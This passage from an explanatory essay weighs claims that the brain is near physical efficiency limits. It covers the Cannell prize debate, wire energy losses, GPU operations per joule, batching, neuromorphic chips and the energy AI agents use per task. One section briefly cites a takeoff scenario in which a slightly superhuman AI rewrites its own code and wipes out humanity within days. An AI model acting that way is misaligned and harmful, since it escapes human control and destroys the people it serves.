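In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, posted a few days later, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a cash prize for checking Cannell's technical claims. DaemonicSigil reported in that thread having worked through the mathematics and found that energy on the order of kT is enough to erase a bit with high reliability. Bérut's glass-bead experiment also counts against the claim about 50% errors, since up to about 95% of its slow erasures succeeded while releasing only a few kT of heat, compared with the 39 kT in one electronvolt. But each of those erasures took seconds,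 and a 95% success rate is far too unreliable for a computer, so the experiment doesn't show that a fast and reliable device could operate near the bound.

DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, but Cannell has a good case on the engineering, since a chip that recovered its signal energy would have to work very differently from today's chips. In 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as roughly one researcher and some graduate students.

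The rest of this disagreement was about wording. Cannell had often written that the brain is near the "thermodynamic" limits of computation, which readers could easily take to mean that no future invention could do much better. When commenters objected, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

It is less clear which limit Yudkowsky had in mind. Cannell argues that it must have been the conventional one, because Yudkowsky blames the brain's inefficiency on pumping ions, which would hardly matter in a comparison with an exotic superconducting computer. But a conventional chip cannot reach a benchmark of kT ln 2 per bit, because it loses the whole energy of the bit. The two men were measuring the brain against standards that differ by a factor of about 50, which still leaves a factor of 10,000 to explain.

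### What the ions at a synapse are for

Most of the remaining gap comes from the synapse. Yudkowsky argued in the prize thread that Cannell's conclusion failed a basic sanity check. About 10,000 transmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, thousands of ions then flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump all of them back. Each of these steps is irreversible. He couldn't see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency.

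Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. A digital circuit with the same functions might need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why a synapse needs 10,000 molecules to perform them. Another commenter asked whether the exact amount of transmitter was supposed to carry information.

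On Cannell's account it does, at least approximately, because a larger number of particles gives a more precise current. His rule makes it possible to work out how much the assumed precision matters. The table compares the minimum energy at 0.1 eV per particle with the 10^-14 joules or so that a real synaptic transmission uses:

| Precision | Particles needed | Minimum energy | Real synapse compared with the minimum |
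|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 10^-15 joules | 10 times |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10^-17 joules | 600 times |
| 4 bits | 256 | 4 × 10^-18 joules | 2,400 times |
| 1 bit | 4 | 6 × 10^-20 joules | 160,000 times |

The synapse is about as efficient as Cannell says if it performs an 8-bit operation, but nearly as wasteful as Yudkowsky says if it performs a 1-bit operation. Cannell acknowledges that anyone who thinks a synapse does only a one-bit operation will "obviously" find it wasteful by many orders of magnitude.

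The evidence favours something in between. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits for the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and Carlsmith found estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five. Cannell's case for 8 bits relies mostly on artificial networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well, though they can run on 4 or fewer. He also argues that the most precise synapses dominate the average energy. If one synapse in ten had 8-bit precision and the others had very little, the average minimum energy would fall only about tenfold, leaving real synapses about 100 times above it.

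DaemonicSigil's more basic objection was that a machine doesn't have to multiply with analogue currents. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally discards at most 16 bits of input, so at 0.02 eV per bit the minimum energy is below 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. The analogue method needs about 6,000 eV.

But a multiplier could reach 0.32 eV only by recovering its signal energy and erasing none of its intermediate results. Carlsmith put an 8-bit multiplier at about 3,000 transistors. If each transistor switches once, at Cannell's 1 eV, and the wiring raises the total tenfold, the multiplication takes 30,000 eV. A conventional digital circuit would then use several times as much energy as the analogue one. Physics allows a multiplication to use 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's synapse uses, and his limit holds only for conventional computing.

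Other commenters doubted that these multiplications are the right thing to count. One wrote that simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas is doing 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work. Similarly, a synapse may behave like a multiplier even if thinking requires far fewer than 10^15 multiplications per second. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the July 2023 announcement of the winners, added that FLOP/s describes what a whole computer can do with any numbers a user supplies, and nobody can give a brain a million pairs of numbers and get a million products back a second later.

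Cannell replied that people rate a GPU by its peak FLOP/s even when a badly written program wastes most of that capacity. In his view, how well the brain uses its synapses is a question about software. This definition of hardware efficiency is consistent, but it makes the result much less informative, because each synapse could do its job almost perfectly even if the brain needed only a hundredth of them. One commenter who had initially agreed with Cannell redid the calculation and concluded that a millionfold saving was plausible on some estimates of how much the brain computes, but not on others.

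### The energy needed to move a bit

Cannell's argument about wires held up worst. DaemonicSigil pointed out that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down at the other end can recover the energy used to launch it. Cannell had already made an exception for light and superconductors, which he considers too bulky or impractical to replace the short wires on a chip. The two therefore disagreed mainly about ordinary wires.

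Steven Byrnes, who has a physics PhD, took this up in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He rejects the picture of a wire as a chain of nanometre-long elements copying a bit from one to the next. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the whole wire rises together. It never holds separate bits that the chip would have to erase. Energy is lost because the wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, which stores charge. The loss is proportional to the square of the voltage:

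energy per bit ≈ ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out clearly from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler, so their wires use roughly half a million (700²) times as much energy as they need to.

For an ordinary chip, Byrnes's formula gives an energy loss of about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), and Cannell's gives 10 to 100. Both are close to the real figure. Cannell took his formula's match with real chips as strong evidence for his model, but Byrnes gets a similar answer from textbook electronics, in which the loss depends on a voltage that engineers could in principle lower.

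Lowering the voltage would be very hard. Engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter next to each transistor or invent a switch that works at about a millivolt. Researchers have tried switches based on moving mechanical contacts, stacks of material that turn voltage into strain and back, and quantum tunnelling. Byrnes thinks at least some of these approaches are physically sound, but he isn't counting on any of them to reach commercial chips.

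A commenter called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, checked Cannell's limit against the manufacturer's figures for a thick coaxial cable, which imply that a 1-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts over 100 metres. From the strength of the remaining signal and the expected noise, spxtr calculated that the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the low end of Cannell's range.

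Cannell responded that he had meant the limit for the dense wiring on a chip, and that complete coaxial systems use 1 to 5 femtojoules. As spxtr noted, that figure includes the powered electronics at each end, so it reveals little about the energy used by the wire itself. Cannell later called his use of "fundamental" regrettable. He now describes a trade-off in which a wire can save energy by being thicker or slower. As evidence, he points out that the thinnest axons use about as much energy per bit per nanometre as his formula predicts, that thicker insulated axons use perhaps 20 times less, and that copper wires cover a similar range. He doubts that evolution and engineers would have arrived at the same trade-off by chance.

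This claim is more reasonable and may well be true of anything made from cells, since axons conduct with salt water and protein channels and evolution had no copper to use. But it doesn't set a limit for machines. Another commenter checked the engineering papers behind Cannell's model and concluded that Cannell had misread them. The papers estimate the energy needed to copy a bit to several neighbouring switches in a maximally dense chip, and they use the ordinary capacitor formula for long wires.

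### Size and cooling

Cannell also argued that heat prevents a brain-like computer from being much smaller than the brain. He calculated that without cooling, a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A commenter objected that this formula describes an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. Shorter wires would also use less power, and the commenter argued that if the wires used all the energy, a smaller brain might run no hotter than a large one. Liquid nitrogen could remove far more heat than blood, which is at most about 2.5°C cooler than the brain.

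Cannell replied that shrinking the brain wouldn't change the power its synapses need, but the surface available for cooling would shrink with the square of the brain's width. He seems to be right, and this explains why an animal can't easily have a smaller brain of the same ability. It isn't much of an obstacle for a data centre, which can use pumps and refrigeration.

Gietelink Oldenziel gave prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested working through the example of a cable. He describes himself as a layman and judged the entries on whether they brought new technical arguments, so the awards don't settle who was right. He had previously given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but by the end of the contest he was "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires was probably invalid.

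### From efficiency to the speed of takeoff

The dispute attracted so much attention because Cannell uses his claim about the brain to predict the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He was answering a scenario, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient and wipes out humanity within days or hours. Cannell argues that if the brain is close to the practical limits, an AI that matched it would have little to gain from better hardware, and takeoff would be slower.

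Cannell sees the chip industry as evidence that the brain is close to practical limits. Manufacturers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while their chips are still less efficient than the brain, which he would not expect if the brain were a million times worse than the practical limit. But this shows only that one technology is running out of easy improvements. Yudkowsky mentioned a report that analogue hardware could cut the energy of a multiply-and-add step a hundredfold, and Cannell thought that sounded about right. Forethought's estimate of a further 200-fold gain within current chip technology also suggests considerable room for improvement.

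Cannell's better argument against an overnight takeoff doesn't depend on the brain being efficient. Six orders of magnitude is roughly the gap between Intel's 286 processor, from the 1980s, and the RTX 4090 graphics card. That improvement took a whole industry about 40 years. Even if physics allows another improvement of that size, an AI would still have to design, build and test the hardware.

Several commenters thought energy efficiency was irrelevant, because an AI doesn't have to run on 20 watts. One wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Byrnes calculated that even if a human-level system used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost well under his local minimum wage. He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them.

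Cannell agreed that chips were a tighter constraint than power, and argued that both would limit the number of AIs. He estimated that the world's entire power output would support only about 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each. But he accepted that millions of human-level AIs thinking 1,000 times faster than people would be transformative. If so, the brain's efficiency affects how much a takeoff would cost and how long it would take, but doesn't prevent machines from greatly outperforming people.

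Efficiency may matter more for who can run such a system. In the comments on the prize announcement, one reader suggested that if human-level AI always needs 10 kilowatts, governments have some hope of controlling it, since few individuals could build such a system at home. Another replied that 10 kilowatts is about one rack in a data centre, and that a powerful desktop computer already draws 1 kilowatt. A 10-kilowatt minimum would do little to restrain a company.

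Better software is the other way to work around a hardware limit, since rewriting a program can get far more out of the same chip. One commenter pointed out that Einstein didn't have twice the neurons or use twice the watts of an average person, and that some scientists seem to be 100 times as productive as others. If people's output can vary that much on about 20 watts, the brain's energy efficiency can't show that human thinking is near its limit.

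Cannell argues that the brain's software is probably efficient too, because its wiring and learning rules evolved over the same period as its cells. He attributes much of the difference between people to what they have learned. He also notes that elephants and whales have plenty of room for larger brains but evolved broadly similar numbers of neurons to ours. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and it is considerably weaker. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, run on food that people could hunt and gather, and start learning anew in each person. AI developers face none of these constraints and can copy a trained system as often as their hardware allows.

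In the same debate, Cannell said the largest effect of digital minds would probably come from their speed. He estimated that a machine exactly as efficient as the brain could run 1,000 times faster on about 10 kilowatts, the power of that single rack.

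## Brains and AI chips compared per joule

Today's AI chips have published specifications, so their energy efficiency can be compared with the brain's. The result depends heavily on how precisely the chip stores numbers and on whether the comparison includes the energy used to fetch data from memory.

### Operations per joule on current chips

The H100 is a GPU that AI companies have used widely since 2022. Its maker, NVIDIA, rates it at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and up to 700 watts. That speed assumes that half of a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. In dense arithmetic, where the chip does every multiplication, the speed is half as high, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. An H100 therefore does:

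989 × 10^12 operations per second ÷ 700 joules per second = 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule

The table applies the same calculation to the dense rates that NVIDIA lists for its two Blackwell chips and for Rubin, the GPU in its newest system, Vera Rubin. All rates are for floating-point numbers, and a dash means that the sources used here list no rate.

| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit (trillion per joule) | 8-bit (trillion per joule) | 4-bit (trillion per joule) |
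|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | – | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | – | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

Rubin's power is the least certain number here. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance comparisons, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a rating of 2,300 watts. The higher figure would lower the last row by about a fifth.

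Number format makes more difference than chip generation. A Rubin GPU can do 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 33 trillion 64-bit ones, a thousandfold difference. Speed can also differ between formats of the same length. Rubin's peak is 17,500 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but 250 trillion for 8-bit integers, because NVIDIA gave most of the chip's circuits to floating point. The widely quoted figure of 50,000 trillion for Rubin is a 4-bit rate that assumes sparsity.

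Rubin does more than twice as many operations per joule as Blackwell in both 8-bit and 4-bit formats, based on NVIDIA's published figures. Sharma concludes that Rubin is not clearly more efficient as a chip, but his Blackwell figures for those formats are more than twice NVIDIA's.

### The brain next to the chips

At 20 watts, a brain that does 10^15 operations per second does 5 × 10^13 per joule, or 35 times as many as an H100 using 16-bit numbers. The estimates from synapses and neurons run from 10^13 to 10^17, and at the bottom of that range the chip wins:

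| Brain's operations per second | Compared with H100, 16-bit | Compared with Rubin, 8-bit | Compared with Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Chip 2.8 times better | Chip 19 times better | Chip 39 times better |
| 10^15 | Brain 35 times better | Brain 5 times better | Brain 2.6 times better |
| 10^17 | Brain 3,500 times better | Brain 510 times better | Brain 260 times better |

An H100 matches the brain's efficiency if the brain does about 2.8 × 10^13 operations per second. For Rubin using 4-bit numbers, the break-even point is about 3.9 × 10^14, well inside the usual range of estimates for the brain. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the best chips are already more efficient than the brain at elementary arithmetic.

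The 8-bit column is probably the fairest, because Carlsmith guesses that synapses need no more than 8 bits of precision. One argument for the 4-bit column is that many AI models run well on 4-bit weights. NVIDIA says its own 4-bit format, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, often keeps a trained model's accuracy within 1% of what it achieves with 8-bit numbers. Learning usually needs more precision than running a trained model.

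Cannell reached a similar ratio for older hardware in *Brain Efficiency*. He compared a GPU using about 300 watts with a brain using about 10 watts, assumed they had similar throughput, and concluded that the brain used about a thirtieth as much energy.

### Counting synaptic operations directly

Olin-Ammentorp avoids estimating the brain's FLOP/s by treating the arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation. He uses an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses:

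10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.7 per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule

He then compares this with 170 AI accelerators (chips and systems built to run neural networks) from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey. Most fall below the lower figure of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed it.

Blackwell and Rubin also exceed 3.5 trillion in both of their shorter formats, though no chip in the table above reaches 35 trillion. This comparison overstates the chips' efficiency by a factor of two if a synaptic event is equivalent to multiplying by a weight and adding the result to a total, because chip makers count those as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts the event as one. Halving the chips' 8-bit figures leaves Rubin at 4.9 trillion of these pairs per joule, still above the low estimate for the brain,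 and Blackwell at 2.1 trillion, below it.

Olin-Ammentorp calls the comparison of a synapse with a multiplication "undoubtedly reductive". If a synaptic event is equivalent to 100 FLOP, as in Carlsmith's high estimate, the brain's advantage grows a hundredfold. The survey is better evidence about chips than about the brain. It shows that an accelerator's efficiency depends heavily on its number format, and that even the more efficient accelerators are close to the brain only if each synaptic event performs very little computation.

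### Where the million-fold gap comes from

People often claim that the brain is about a million times more energy-efficient than a computer. One way to get this number is to assume the brain computes as much as an exaflop supercomputer, which does 10^18 FLOP/s. Sharma gives the efficiency of the El Capitan supercomputer as 5.9 × 10^10 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^18 FLOP/s takes 17 megawatts, which is 850,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

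Most of this gap comes from what the comparison assumes:

- Using 10^18 operations per second for the brain instead of 10^15 multiplies the gap by 1,000.
- Using El Capitan instead of an H100 multiplies it by 24. El Capitan's figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while the H100's is for 16-bit arithmetic.
- The remaining factor is 35, the brain's advantage over an H100 at 10^15 operations per second.

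Only a small part of the factor of 24 comes from comparing El Capitan's measured speed on a standard benchmark with the H100's theoretical peak. An H100 doing 64-bit arithmetic peaks at about 10^11 operations per joule, less than twice El Capitan's measured figure.

Some researchers estimate that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second or more. If they are right, it is much more energy-efficient than AI chips. But nothing known about synapses suggests that they need the 64-bit precision of a scientific supercomputer, so such a machine is a poor choice for the comparison.

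Comparing power alone ignores how much work each system does. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as one brain, but it also serves a very large number of people at once. Olin-Ammentorp makes the same objection to comparing an H100's hundreds of watts directly with the brain's 20.

### Power outside the chip

A GPU needs a network, a cooling system and ordinary processors to feed it data. NVIDIA gives a design power of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs, which is about 3,150 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. Including that equipment's power lowers Rubin's efficiency with 8-bit numbers from 9.7 trillion to 5.6 trillion operations per joule.

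A whole data centre also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in distribution. NVIDIA's specifications put 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU, which is less than the rack alone needs per GPU. NVIDIA assumes the GPUs won't all need full power at once, so software can move spare power between them and operators can install up to 40% more. But it calculates the site's total speed by multiplying each GPU's peak by 40,000, so dividing that speed by 100 megawatts would overstate the site's efficiency. Without the extra 40%, the site would hold about 29,000 GPUs at 3,500 watts each and perform about 5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, half the figure for the chip alone.

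The brain's 20 watts also exclude the power used by the heart, which pumps the blood that feeds and cools the brain, and by the lungs, which supply its oxygen. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would cut the brain's efficiency by a factor of five, more than site overheads cut Rubin's. That would count too much, since most of the body does other things, but a comparison that includes the power used by a data centre's pumps should probably include part of the heart's.

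Design power is a planning figure, and NVIDIA warns that it doesn't predict what a rack will use on a given job. A chip waiting for data does less arithmetic but also draws less power, so its efficiency may fall less than its speed. Sharma estimates that AI hardware in 2026 realistically achieves 10^12 FLOP per joule after allowing for cooling, networks, memory and idle time. This estimate is based on peak rates, not measurements. If it is right, a brain doing 10^15 operations per second would be 50 times as energy-efficient as the hardware.

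### Fetching weights from memory

The largest omission from peak figures is memory. An H100 can hold 80 gigabytes, but nearly all of it is in separate memory chips beside the processor. The processor has only 50 megabytes of cache and 34 megabytes of registers, where it keeps the numbers it is working on. The fastest kind of memory uses six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that it has hardly shrunk in recent chip generations. Engineers therefore can't fit much more of it next to the arithmetic circuits.

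Suppose a language model has 10 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 10 gigabytes. In a standard model, the H100 has to read all of them to produce each token (a word or part of one). This takes 3 milliseconds at the chip's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about 20 billion operations, takes a hundredth of a millisecond at the peak 8-bit rate. With one user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

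The problem is much worse for a brain-sized network. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory in any of the 170 accelerators was 288 gigabytes, less than 1/200 of the low estimate.

*Brain Efficiency* works out how much energy this takes. Cannell supposes that the network has 10^15 bits of weights, which the GPU keeps in memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Moving one bit one nanometre takes about 10^-19 joules on his estimate, and 3 centimetres is 3 × 10^7 nanometres. Reading every weight once therefore takes:

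10^15 bits × 3 × 10^7 nanometres × 10^-19 joules = 3,000 joules

The machine has to do this for every step, so running at 100 steps a second takes 300 kilowatts. That is 15,000 times the brain's power, not counting the energy used for arithmetic.

The exact number is debatable because it relies on Cannell's formula for wires. Byrnes's figure of 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, for wires on an ordinary chip, would give about 33 kilowatts. The energy that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites for fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory implies about 2 megawatts. All of these are far above the roughly 700 watts that an H100 needs for 10^15 FLOP/s.

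Current hardware leads to a similar conclusion. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing 10^15 bits takes about 430 of them. At NVIDIA's stated memory speed, reading all those bits 100 times a second takes about 650 GPUs, which would draw about 1.2 megawatts at 1,800 watts each. But the arithmetic for one brain-equivalent, using 8-bit numbers, would take only about 6% of one Rubin GPU's arithmetic capacity.

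The brain avoids moving weights around because each synapse both stores its weight and applies it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, and Cannell estimates that there are about 10,000 weights for each output.

### Sharing the cost among users

AI companies reduce the cost of fetching weights by serving many users together. The chip loads a group of weights, applies them to every user's data and then loads the next group, a method called batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

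energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of users in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the extra energy for each user. As b grows, each user's share of k shrinks towards zero, but m stays the same.

In Cannell's example, k is 3,000 joules for each step. If one copy of the network needs 10^15 FLOP/s, each of its 100 steps a second takes 10^13 operations, so m is about 7 joules on an H100. The power for each copy is then:

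| Copies sharing the weights | Energy per step for each copy | Power for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,007 joules | 300 kilowatts |
| 100 | 37 joules | 3.7 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 10 joules | 1 kilowatt |
| 10,000 | 7.4 joules | 740 watts |

With enough copies running, the power per copy approaches the 700 watts needed for arithmetic alone, which is 35 times the brain's 20 watts. Cannell similarly points out that holding one brain-sized network took about a thousand GPUs in 2021, but those same GPUs could then run a thousand copies of it.

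Large batches have drawbacks that the brain avoids, since it responds quickly and efficiently with a batch of one. In Olin-Ammentorp's data for 12 language models, the time between tokens grows with batch size, and beyond some point a larger batch adds delay without saving energy. Each user's conversation also needs some memory of its own.

Batching also requires all the copies to use the same weights. This suits a company that serves one model to millions of people. If the copies each learned from their own experience, as people do, their weights would become different and the chip would have to load each set separately. A thousand copies of one mind could therefore use far less energy than a thousand different minds of the same size.

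Another way to cut the traffic is to fetch a weight only when a spike arrives. Cannell's machine reads every weight 100 times a second, but a synapse that receives 0.7 spikes a second uses its weight only 0.7 times a second. Skipping the unused reads would cut the traffic about 140-fold and reduce the power it uses to around 2 kilowatts, on his figures. GPUs can't easily do this because their memory delivers data in large blocks, and they waste most of each block when the weights they need are scattered.

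### Neuromorphic chips as an engineering test

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain to avoid this waste, often by imitating spiking neurons. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, September 2026) describes how the chips bring memory and processing closer together and compute only when something happens. In an event camera, for example, each pixel responds individually when the scene changes, whereas an ordinary camera captures a full frame dozens of times a second. Operators already use event cameras in space to track objects and debris. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power. These jobs suit the approach unusually well because most of the scene stays the same from one moment to the next.

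IBM's NorthPole chip keeps a network's weights beside its arithmetic circuits but doesn't use spikes. In 2023, IBM researchers reported in *Science* that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. Both ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network small enough to fit in one NorthPole chip's 224 megabytes of memory. A year later, the researchers ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of the chips and reported about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU that responded fastest.

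That second comparison favours NorthPole, because a GPU set up to respond as fast as possible uses small batches and can't spread the work of loading weights over many users. NorthPole is still good evidence that data movement accounts for much of a GPU's energy use on such tasks. But storing all the weights on the chips becomes impractical for very large networks. Storing even 59 terabytes, the low estimate for the brain's synapses, would take about 260,000 NorthPole chips. Other designs have the same limit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that even the Cerebras CS-3, whose processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, may need external memory.

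Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is closer to the brain in design. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is up to 130 times the brain's power for about 1/75 as many neurons and less than 1/700 as many synapses, although Intel says its neurons can run up to 20 times faster than biological ones.

Intel reported that Hala Point did more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on a deep neural network, which would put it well within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. But the input was random noise, so the network wasn't doing a useful task. Intel had also removed nine in ten of the network's connections, and only about one in ten neurons was active at each step, so Hala Point could skip about 99% of the arithmetic in the full network.

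Intel's figure seems to include the operations that Hala Point skipped. Intel claims that the system can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional networks, but lists its capacity for synaptic operations as 380 trillion per second, about fifty times lower. At 2,600 watts, the lower figure works out to about 1.5 × 10^11 synaptic operations per joule, roughly 24 to 240 times fewer than Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain. Hala Point and the brain both save a great deal of energy by skipping unnecessary work, but each operation that Hala Point carries out still seems to use far more energy than a synaptic operation in the brain.

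## What today's AI models use to train and to work

AI models now do a good deal of professional work, especially in programming, so they provide a check on the estimates drawn from the brain. If a model does part of a person's work on far less than 10^15 FLOP/s, that suggests the estimate is too high, at least for that part.

### Operations per token

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but developers who release their weights for download do. The French company Mistral AI, for example, says its recent Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which 52 billion are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that only four of them, plus one shared expert, are used at each step.

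Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition per token:

52 × 10^9 active parameters × 2 = about 10^11 FLOP per token

Mistral Large 4 needs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate 50 tokens a second. That is half the low end of the usual range for the brain and 1/200 of the round figure of 10^15. People speak more slowly, at about 200 words a minute, or about 7 tokens a second by Olin-Ammentorp's count of two tokens per word. The model would need 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s to match that speed.

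This calculation leaves out some of the computing. A language model compares each new token with the earlier ones in its context (the text it is working from), so each token takes more arithmetic as the context grows. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. The model also processes input much faster than it generates output, because it can process many input tokens at once. If its first attempt fails, it may have to start again. Many jobs now use several copies of the model in parallel, though reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take 200 copies generating output at once.

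Memory is a larger omission, because the hardware has to hold all 1.05 trillion parameters, including the 95% that are not used for any given token. With 8-bit weights, they take up about a terabyte, and Mistral's examples run the model on eight GPUs. A terabyte is still a small fraction of the 59 to 590 terabytes that Olin-Ammentorp estimates for the brain's synapses.

### What a model of this size can do

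Mistral Large 4 does best in computer security. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that it solved 18 of 19 hacking challenges within 40 minutes in one test. It is much less reliable on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step procedures largely on its own. It succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. These are Mistral's own figures. Gerke adds that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of it in software development. Those models may use much more compute per token.

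The brain also does many things that these tests don't measure, such as controlling a body, processing a continuous stream of sights and sounds, and learning as it goes. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can take notes but doesn't build up skill the way a new employee does. The estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s cover all of the brain's activity, and nobody knows what share of that goes to the kind of work that Mistral Large 4 does.

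The model is therefore good evidence that much skilled work with text and code needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence as a whole, and it doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who estimated how much compute would be enough.

### Energy per prompt and per task

The energy figures point the other way for the most demanding uses. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI models use and adjusted them to cover the same equipment: the processors, the servers around them and the data centre's cooling and power supply. Dividing his central values by 20 watts gives the time a brain could run on the same energy:

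| Unit of work | Energy (watt-hours) | Range | Time for a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200 to 5,900 | 4.5 days |

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent calls a model repeatedly and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, between calls.

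The first row is the most reliable. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Altman has given 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query, but did not explain how OpenAI calculated it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled large commercial systems in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026) and got a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Nine of the ten estimates behind the figure for reasoning models come from one modelling study.

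Nobody has measured the energy used by the leading commercial agents. The figure of 150 watt-hours per prompt comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an article in The Climate Brink in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates the energy used by his own work with Anthropic's Claude Code. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. The token counts are exact, because the program logs them. He converted them to energy using three published methods, which put the total between about 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, with a best estimate of 170.

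Most of the uncertainty is about re-reading. An agent re-reads its whole context at each step, and re-read tokens made up 96% of Hausfather's total. The system saves its earlier calculations, so a re-read token takes less energy than a new one, but Anthropic doesn't say how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, based on Anthropic's prices, and tried values from 1% to 25%.

Hausfather is also an unusually heavy user. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, while Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 watt-hours for his own. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a study in which agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy per query as a single call to a model. Multiplying the energy of a short chat answer by those figures gives 21 to 46 watt-hours, which a brain uses in one to two hours.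 An ordinary agent task probably uses less energy than Hausfather's average.

Counting operations gives a much lower estimate for the same prompts. Hausfather's average prompt involved processing about 120,000 tokens, excluding re-reading. If Claude used 10^11 FLOP per token, as Mistral Large 4 does, that would be 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, which a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 12 seconds. The energy estimate is equivalent to seven and a half hours of a brain's energy use, over 2,000 times as long. AI hardware in realistic use does 50 times fewer operations per joule than such a brain, by Sharma's figure, but that explains only part of the gap. Claude may be much larger than Mistral Large 4, and re-reading a long context takes energy too. The published methods may also overstate the energy per token.

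### The same task for a person and a model

The speed at which people talk is well known. At 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with benchmark results for 12 language models on NVIDIA GPUs and found that the models used less energy per word, as long as they served many users at once.

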